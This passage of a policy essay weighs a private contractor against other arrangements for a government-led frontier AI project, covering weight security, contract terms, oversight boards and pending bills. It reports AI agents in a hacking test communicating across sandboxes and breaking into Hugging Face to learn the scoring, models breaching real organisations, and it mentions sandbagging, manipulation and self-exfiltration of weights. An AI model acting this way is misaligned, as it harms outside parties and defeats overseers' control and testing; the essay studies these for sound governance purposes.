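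RAND listed protective measures for each level after interviewing about 30 experts. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

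The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, no lab, private or government, could keep the weights from a determined state.

### How secure the labs are now

Frontier labs don't publish their security levels, and secrecy about defenses is reasonable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details to avoid telling attackers too much. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that argues for stronger protection, puts frontier labs broadly at SL3, with some SL4 measures at Anthropic. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, apparently an older assessment, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3. Neither estimate comes from an audit, but both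 place the labs below the level needed to stop standard state operations.

Anthropic's description of its own security is consistent with this. The company has said that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. Its newer safety policy adds protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic wrote in the policy that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that make weight security part of their published safety policies, so the labs at least agree that it matters.

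The lapses that became public in 2026 involved company mistakes and unauthorized use by contractors, not elite spies. In March, a mistake in Anthropic's content management system revealed Claude Mythos before the company meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, Anthropic learned from an outsider that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors were using models without permission, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the contractors' route to the models had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The most important defenses held, since nobody took the weights or broke into the core network.

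### Why a lab might be the weaker guardian

The case against a private lab starts with its staff. AI researchers change employers often, talk at conferences and share results widely with colleagues, because open discussion speeds up the work. Most have no security clearance, and nobody checks their debts and foreign contacts the way the government checks a nuclear weapons designer's. Experts at the RAND workshop on research methods considered the most important threat to be human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and drawing out secrets in friendly conversation.

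A lab also sells access to its models over the internet, so it can't isolate them. RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, warned that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops.

Competition discourages labs from fixing these problems. A company that spent six months rebuilding its data centers for SL5 could lose its lead to one that didn't. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would put it under pressure to rush.

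A single-contractor project could make matters worse by creating two copies of the finished model, one for the government and one for the lab to sell. Let g be the chance that a foreign state steals the government's copy, and c the chance that it steals the company's. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets at least one is:

1 − (1 − g)(1 − c)

Suppose, with invented percentages, that g is 2% and c is 20%. The result is then 21.6%, and making the government's copy perfectly safe would reduce it only to 20%. A government lab with no customers would not need the second copy, which is the best security reason to prefer a government lab.

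### When a lab's own agents attack outsiders

Besides preventing theft, labs have to contain their own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 it became clear that labs had failed at this too.

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it found out on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

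On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

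Background checks on employees would not have prevented any of this. To contain an agent, a lab has to cut it off from outside networks, limit what it can do, and watch it closely enough to notice trouble quickly. Some of these measures also protect against thieves, since a network that lets very little data out obstructs both. But a list of authorized users doesn't restrain a model that is already running on the lab's computers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its own weights to outside computers even before training is complete. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts both the theft of weights and a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents.

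A government lab would have to run equally capable agents, probably with fewer people who understood them, and no agency has a public record of containing such systems. If OpenAI had run its test on a network with no route to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whether the network belonged to OpenAI or the Energy Department. The July incidents are good evidence that labs set up their tests carelessly, but they do little to show that officials would have been more careful.

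### Secrets the government failed to keep

The Manhattan Project had guarded sites and censored mail, but Soviet intelligence still got the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and passed detailed technical information to the Soviets. The Americans had relied on British officials to vet him. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also spied at Los Alamos. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months.

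These men already had access, so they didn't need to break in. They stole knowledge rather than a bomb, so the case is closer to stealing AI research methods than to stealing weights. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. But Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the bomb's problems, because he thought this would speed up the work. An AI project would also have to choose between limiting what its researchers know and letting them share ideas to work faster.

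In a more recent case, a government agency had failings much like those private labs are criticized for. In 2016 a CIA programmer stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish the next year. A CIA task force found that the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems, and that its everyday security had become "woefully lax", with employees sharing administrator passwords. The task force admitted that the agency might never have noticed the loss if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead of making them public.

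In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that Chinese state hackers had reached some of its workstations and unclassified documents through a vendor's software. In July 2025 the Energy Department said that attackers had used a flaw in Microsoft software to affect a very small number of its systems, including some at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. These cases are weak evidence of how well the government protects its classified networks. But in 2010 Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed that malicious code from a flash drive had spread through Central Command's classified and unclassified systems in 2008.

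Senior officials can also give away plans. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of a coming strike on Yemen to a Signal group chat that mistakenly included a journalist. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that he had broken department policy by sending this information through the app on his personal phone.

This doesn't prove that private labs keep secrets as well as the government does. Foreign spies have attacked agencies harder and for longer, and the public rarely hears about the attacks that fail. But government ownership doesn't provide security by itself. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, along with Google and Microsoft, among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

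### What a facility clearance covers

A private company that handles classified information must follow government security rules. It first needs a **facility clearance**, a formal decision that it may have access to classified information up to a certain level. A company can get one only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires access.

For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and controls the company. Certain senior managers must get personal clearances, and the company must appoint a security officer and set up a program to detect insider threats. If foreign investors have too much influence, the company may have to put its classified work under a separate board of cleared US citizens. Employees who handle secrets also need clearances, and government inspectors must approve the computers those employees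 use. Anthropic went through this kind of vetting for 18 months.

The rules cover classified information and the people, rooms and computers that handle it, but not most of the company's other work. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab's existing models and methods would therefore normally fall outside the rules. The vendor contractors got into Mythos Preview through commercial platforms, which Anthropic's vetting for classified work was not designed to protect.

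An agency could classify the project's model from the start because the lab would be producing it for the government. But the agency would have to decide when the project began. If it classified only the final training run, a year of unclassified experiments could reveal most of the methods.

Other federal rules cover sensitive information that is not classified. RAND requires NIST SP 800-171, the standard for defense contractors that handle such information, at SL3. It requires FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud services, at SL4, and protection equivalent to the top-secret rules at SL5. Each standard is only one item on RAND's list for that level, so a lab could comply with it and still fall short of the level. A contract with ordinary defense security terms might therefore leave the lab's security about where outsiders think it is already.

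### Private staff on a government-secured site

The lab's employees could instead do the sensitive work at a site that the government secures. This arrangement has precedents. Companies, universities and nonprofits run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons, and Amazon has operated a top-secret cloud for intelligence agencies since 2014.

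The lab would train the model in a guarded data center with no connection to outside networks. Researchers would work from terminals on the site, and equipment would limit how much data could leave. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the equipment let out 1 gigabyte a day, sending out all the weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. But a page describing a new training method would get through in less than a second, and a researcher could also remember the method. The site would therefore protect the weights much better than the methods.

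To protect its research methods, the project would have to restrict its staff. At the highest of the five security levels in the RAND study, staff would need clearances or equivalent vetting, could not work remotely, would face limits on travel, and might live on the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that nobody should belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, the closed groups that divide up the secrets. They concede that this is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

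If these restrictions slowed research by a quarter, a 12-month program would take 16 months. The four-month delay is about as long as the gap between leading American labs. The one-quarter figure is a guess, since nobody has tried to do frontier AI research this way. In the RAND study, experts who wanted the strictest measures and those who worried about the burden mostly agreed about the threat and that the measures would be burdensome. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth that burden.

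The project would also lose many of the foreign researchers who can't get top-secret clearances. It could keep some of them on unclassified work, but that part of the research would then be outside the protected site. The researchers it turned away might join rival labs or leave the country.

A secure site would also reduce outside scrutiny of safety. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the victim disclosed it and METR could investigate and publish. If a similar accident happened in a classified project, the investigators would need clearances, and the agency could keep their findings secret. Other labs might then repeat the mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for technical staff to raise safety concerns anonymously, through a representative. That might get a warning to the project's leaders, but not to other developers.

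Good rules still have to be enforced. In 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories, a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The report criticized a "culture of arrogance" at the laboratories and at Energy Department headquarters. Private and university contractors ran those laboratories on government sites, under rules the department was supposed to enforce.

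The site might also take too long to prepare. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, and Congress would have to fund the government's share. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study that called SL5 impossible at the time, proposes a national effort to reach it faster. If AIR-10 is only two or three years away, the project would probably have to start with weaker protection than SL5.

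A quicker first step would be to protect the most dangerous models that a lab uses only internally, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends. Customers don't use these models, so the lab can isolate them without shutting down its business.

### One rich target or several poorer ones

Forethought noted that a single project leaves less to defend but attracts stronger attacks. Suppose China has a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of four similar labs, and the chances are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. China would concentrate its efforts on a single project, but that project would be riskier than the four labs only if this raised China's chance of success from 20% to more than 59%.

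But China could still steal from the other three labs. Suppose the contractor reaches SL5 while its closest rival stays at SL3 and is three months behind. A Chinese agency that can't break into the contractor could steal the rival's model instead, so the expensive secure site would protect only a three-month lead. That lead could still be worth a great deal if the contractor were using its model to rapidly speed up its own research. Otherwise, the government would get more protection by improving security at every leading lab.

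### Does the owner matter?

Most of the security gap between a private lab and a government one comes from the rules each follows and the resources each has, and much less from who owns it. If the government bought a frontier lab and changed nothing else, the lab would be no harder to steal from. A private lab could make theft much harder by moving its training to an isolated site, vetting its staff and accepting inspections.

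The government and the lab each have resources that the other needs. The government can investigate people's backgrounds, share intelligence about foreign spies and post armed guards. A frontier lab can pay engineers more and change its systems quickly. It also understands its AI agents better than any government agency does, even if it failed to contain them in July.

Ownership does affect which rules a lab is likely to accept. A government lab can work under classified rules from the start, while a company must agree to them and will resist any that delay its products. The company also has a commercial reason to put its own copy of the finished model online. A government lab can also feel pressure to put results ahead of security, as the CIA's hacking unit did, but it has no paying customers waiting for the model. The workshop participant's objection is therefore much stronger against a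 contract that lets the lab sell the project's model over the internet than against one that keeps the model on an isolated site.

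## Could contract terms answer the objections, or would another arrangement work better?

If rules matter more than ownership, many objections to a private contractor become questions about the contract's terms. A well-drafted contract could answer some of these objections fairly well. But the government can terminate almost any contract it signs, which limits the value of its other promises.

### The government's right to leave

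Federal contracts normally include a **termination for convenience** clause, which lets an agency end the contract if officials decide that doing so is in the government's interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor must then stop work and hand over the finished and unfinished material the contract covers. It recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. To win more, it must prove that officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion, which is difficult.

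Leaving the termination clause out of the contract doesn't help the contractor. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had canceled a housing project at Fort Polk after deciding to deactivate the post. The builder's contract had no termination clause, but the court read one into it because procurement rules required one, so the builder could not recover the profits it had expected.

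Suppose a lab is two thirds of the way through work that will cost $9 billion, at a 10% profit. If the agency ends the contract, the lab gets its $6 billion of costs and $600 million of profit, and loses the remaining $300 million of profit. It could also lose business from customers it turned away to free up chips, and the clause doesn't pay for that loss.

The lab has no matching right to leave. But an "other transaction" agreement is exempt from most procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate who may end it and when. A safety-focused lab might ask for the right to withdraw if officials overrule a failed safety test. An agency that depended on the lab would be reluctant to agree, although this right would not let the lab block the officials' decision.

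The contract would need little new drafting to let the agency stop the work. A standard clause lets the agency order a contractor to stop for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The agency must then either cancel the order or end the work, and it adjusts the price and schedule to cover the cost of stopping. But the order covers only work under the contract. Unless the contract defined the project broadly, the lab could move its best researchers to a similar commercial model.

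### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safety features for a project under direct government control, but several would suit a contractor. In her proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated person, who would have to comply. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would decide when to resume.

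This would give a lab's researchers real power while leaving the final decision to the government. It would also be cheap, since an hour's halt would waste less than $1 million with the $30 billion of chips in the earlier cost example. For a similar reason, Toyota lets any worker on its production line stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse the power, so a more cautious agency might instead let staff request a halt and require a quick answer.

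One engineer's concern isn't enough to justify a pause of several months. The contract could require the lab to report to the agency each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, grows by a certain factor. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two to time its own tests, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six. If effective compute grew tenfold, a factor of two would trigger three reports, while a factor of four or six would trigger only one.

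The project would also have fixed checkpoints before and after the main training run, before staff use the model internally, and before anyone gives it new permissions. At each one, the developers would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. The board would need a supermajority to let them continue.

These checkpoints could fail because, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, nobody knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Models can sometimes detect a test and deliberately do badly on it. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. An agency worried about China would probably refuse to sign such a strict contract, or sign it and then accept weak safety cases. A more workable contract might name a few tests with a pass mark for each, and require the board to vote after any failure.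 It would also need a procedure for changing the tests, since they will go out of date during a project that lasts several years.

A contract can't give such a board authority over the president, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create it. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, at most three from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but she wants the AI board's decisions to be binding.

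A president could still disable the board by removing its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, and left it without a quorum. The law creating an AI board could bar the project from passing a checkpoint while the board lacks a quorum. A president who wanted the project to move quickly would then have a reason to fill the seats, though he could choose members who would vote to approve it.

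### Evaluators who report to Congress

Outside evaluators could check what the lab tells officials, especially if the lab can't choose them and the agency can't suppress their findings. If the project were a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could already investigate it. The defense secretary must send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for material that would harm national security.

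The inspector general's office probably lacks people who can judge an AI lab's safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and have no part in deciding whether to continue. This should make it harder for officials to lower the estimate because they want to go ahead.

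The contract would have to guarantee evaluators access to the training records and to the model both before and after safety training, and let them speak privately with staff. Without those rights in writing, a lab could cite trade secrets and limit evaluators to a polished version of the model.

Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may have trouble proving that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that reporting a concern makes a catastrophe less likely. Congress would have to change the law to provide that protection fully, but the contract could forbid the lab from punishing anyone who makes such a report.

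None of this guarantees that Congress would act on what it learned. And if the project were highly secret, the reports might reach only a few members.

### Limits on use, and custody of the weights

A lab could protect itself against new demands by insisting that the limits on the model's use can change only if both sides sign. The contract should state those limits in full rather than rely on current law and policy as OpenAI's contract largely does.

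Anthropic had limits in its contract, and those limits didn't stop the Pentagon from threatening the company. A better term would also say what happens if the two sides can't agree on new limits. The agency could end the contract for convenience and buy from someone else, but it would promise not to exclude the lab from other government work because of the disagreement. That promise would be valuable but hard to enforce, because a court might not let an agency give up its power to act on a security risk by contract.

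A lab would also have a weak remedy if the government broke its promise. The court that hears most federal contract disputes can award money but generally can't order an agency to respect a limit on surveillance, and the lab might struggle to prove that the surveillance had cost it money.

A later law could also override the limits. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer purchased silk from the Army, but a government ban on shipping silk by rail delayed delivery while the price fell. The Supreme Court held that the government did not owe damages when a public act that applied generally interfered with its contract. A new rule for all military AI might override a lab's limits in the same way, though an order aimed at one lab would fit the precedent less well.

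Custody of the model weights affects the lab's bargaining power. Under the Pentagon's usual rules, rights in software depend on who paid for it. If the government paid for all of the development, it can generally use and share the software as it likes. If both sides paid, it can normally share the software for government purposes, including with another contractor. It is unclear how these rules apply to model weights, so the contract should settle the question. Otherwise, the government could give the lab's half-trained model to a rival, even if the lab had paid for most of the computing.

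One solution is to give the half-trained weights to a neutral custodian, perhaps a national laboratory, if the contract ends early. Nobody could resume training for three months, or until the board agreed. In the earlier example, a rival with a copy of the weights could take over in two months. The hold would raise that to five months, so the agency would again do better to grant the three-month pause.

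Officials would worry, with some reason, that the lab could use the hold to extract more money. They would want an exception for emergencies, but an administration that saw the whole project as an emergency could invoke that exception immediately. The hold also couldn't apply to the finished model, because the government's right to take delivery of it is part of what makes the project government-led.

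### A second lab, staged payments and a security annex

An agency that fears choosing the wrong lab can pay another one to stay ready. The Air Force did something similar when it was unhappy with Pratt & Whitney's F100 fighter engine and paid General Electric to develop an alternative. Having a second engine made the threat to switch suppliers credible, and in 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric about three quarters of the next year's order.

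The Pentagon later decided a spare engine for the F-35 fighter wasn't worth the money and ended the program in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on it. A standby AI lab would be easy to cut in the same way. Suppose it costs $500 million a year to keep the lab's staff cleared and a secure site ready. If the government has a 10% chance each year of needing a replacement, and having the lab ready would then save eight months, the average saving is 0.8 months a year. That is $625 million for each month saved, which would seem cheap only to officials who believed they were racing China.

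The standby lab could also fall behind, so the agency could leave the standby role open to any lab that meets its safety and security standards, and choose one when it needs a backup. If that lab then did part of the development, the project would become a consortium under the IAPS definition.

**Staged payments** would let Congress fund the project one checkpoint at a time and stop it without losing the full cost. But if the lab gets paid only when the model passes a test, it has a reason to prefer easy tests. The agency could instead pay for running the test and reporting the result, whether or not the model passes. It could also pay a daily rate while training is stopped, which would be about $20 million with the same $30 billion of chips. Congress would have to set this money aside in advance, because the agency is unlikely to order a stop it can't afford.

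A **security annex** could state which of RAND's security levels the lab must reach, by what date, and for which copies of the model. It could also bar the lab from connecting its own copy to the internet until inspectors approve the defenses. These terms would answer the main security objection to a private contractor, but the lab would lose sales, which would raise the price of the contract.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that outsiders should carry out the inspections. For years it let most contractors assess their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In May 2025 the defense company Raytheon and the firm that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not followed those rules. The Pentagon began to phase in a certification program that November. A payment of that size would mean little to a frontier lab, so the annex should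 bar the lab from starting the next stage of training until the site passes inspection. Officials could still waive the inspection if the project were behind schedule.

A lab that asked for all of these terms would probably lose the contract to one that asked for fewer. The terms are more likely to be adopted if Congress writes them into the law that funds the project, because every bidder would then have the same terms.

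### Other arrangements, by the same tests

The table below compares this improved contract with six alternatives. "Safety influence" means how much people worried about safety could change the pace and precautions. "Freedom from coercion" means how well a lab could refuse new demands, and "competition" means how well rival developers would survive on fair terms. The last two columns cover how soon the money could arrive and how well the arrangement would protect the model. The ratings are judgments, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by one step.

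| Arrangement | Safety influence | Freedom from coercion | Competition | Speed of funding | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contractor with strong terms | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Consortium | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Government lab | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Nationalization | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Part public ownership | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
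| Allied partnership | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Regulation without a project | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |

Regulation does well in the table partly because none of these tests measures whether the government gets a model, which would be its main reason for starting a project.

A consortium avoids choosing one winner, and its members could warn officials about one another's mistakes. But rivals may withhold their most valuable methods, as they did in Sematech, which 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 with federal money to catch up with Japan. The companies had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but because they were unwilling to share their best ones, the consortium shifted toward improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI labs might likewise cooperate on security and testing but hold back their training methods. If they did share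 everything, a spy in any one lab could steal the methods of all of them.

A government lab wouldn't interfere with private companies unless officials took their chips. It could apply Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features directly, and it would have no customers waiting for the model. It would be slow, because it would need public money for the whole project and would have to recruit its researchers first. Its staff might also have less influence than a contractor's, since they could resign but couldn't negotiate terms as a company.

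In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot, increase its spending if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips.

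Belfield argues that a joint project with allies could be more legitimate and less threatening than one led by a single country or company. It might be, since allies would have a say and could object to misuse. But China could see the arrangement as an alliance against it. The plan's later stages would remove competing projects, and several legislatures might have to approve funding. Involving more governments would also give more people access to secrets. Belfield thinks building the institutions could take years or decades, so the partnership is unlikely to control a system that may arrive before 2030.

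### Public shares, charters and nationalization

The government could buy part of a lab instead of hiring it. In August 2025, the government took about a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, using $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. Trump said afterward that he hoped to make many more deals like it. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it little control over what Intel builds.

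The government got more control over U.S. Steel for much less money. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI lab could require the president's consent before each large training run. That would give the government much of the start/stop authority, but it would still need a separate agreement to receive the model.

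If a lab were worth $1 trillion, an ordinary 10% stake would cost $100 billion, about 11 times as much as the $9 billion contract. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 50% public ownership would give the public a large share of the profits, but the government would then make money when the labs it was supposed to restrain released products sooner. If it owned shares in only one lab, it would also have a reason to favor that lab over its rivals.

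Public control doesn't require owning shares. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth at least $1 billion to hold a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Their boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify their companies' safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The plan would give people outside management a vote, though not necessarily a majority. It is still a framework rather than a bill, and it doesn't define an "AI company".

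People now seriously debate full nationalization, which Spencer Ackerman supports and Adam Thierer opposes. The best argument for it is that elected officials should control a technology that could endanger everyone, rather than a company that answers to its shareholders. The government could also stop training without worrying about a share price. The best argument against it is that those officials would control the most powerful AI systems, and no independent company could refuse an unlawful order.

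The case for nationalization depends on officials using their control carefully, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to doubt they would. But private labs haven't been careful enough either, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Nationalization also has practical problems. The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay owners fair value, and a $1 trillion lab would cost about eight times as much as a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Google's AI work would be hard to separate from the rest of the company. The researchers could leave as soon as the government took over.

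### Regulation without a project

At the start of December 2026, the federal government relied mainly on voluntary oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the September White House accord is unenforceable in court, but that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

Trump's executive order of June 2 set up another voluntary system, in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless say a proposed licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Both accounts could be right if labs feel unable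 to refuse a voluntary review, as they might after the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models.

Three proposals in Congress would replace this with binding rules. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The **SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19 and later a draft of the text. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human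 oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also include civil penalties and due process for the companies.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing instead of government staff.

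The **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. It would create an under secretary to license outside assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have blocked many state rules. Trahan has since revised that part, but Obernolte has not formally joined her new version.

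A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems after serious incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model, so under these definitions the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. A lab with $30 billion of chips would lose about the same amount each day by obeying, so the fine alone might not persuade it to stop.

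### What rules can and can't replace

These laws would appeal to a safety-focused lab mainly because its rivals would have to follow them too, so it would lose much less of its lead by pausing. Amodei's outline for legislation includes risk assessments before training and evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The lab could also still go slower than the law required.

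Regulation can still become coercive. An administration that disliked a lab could delay its license or find fault with its tests, and a lab that couldn't release models would suffer much more than one that lost its Pentagon sales. The risk is greatest under MONITOR, because the company would need approval for every covered release. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would protect companies against delay by letting them deploy a model if the National Security Agency didn't finish reviewing it within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. However, an overworked agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

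A law could set security requirements for every leading lab, not just the one under contract. Belfield suggests first requiring labs to tell the government about their defenses, then making the standards stricter as models become more capable. But the government would have to offer its own help, such as background checks, separately.

Regulation needs far less money than a frontier project, but it doesn't necessarily start sooner. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in June 2027, the main rules would start in December 2028, eight months after the most realistic date for the first payment under a contract. The emergency power to halt a model, which is probably the part a government would most regret not having, would begin almost at once.

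The bills may not pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

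Congress could also combine regulation with a contract. If a rule made every American lab stop after failing the same test, the government's contractor could pause without another American lab overtaking it, and officials would still receive a model at the end. But the government would then be regulating its own contractor. The Commerce Department might have to halt a project that the Pentagon was paying for and the president wanted finished, and it couldn't do so if the bill exempted national security work.
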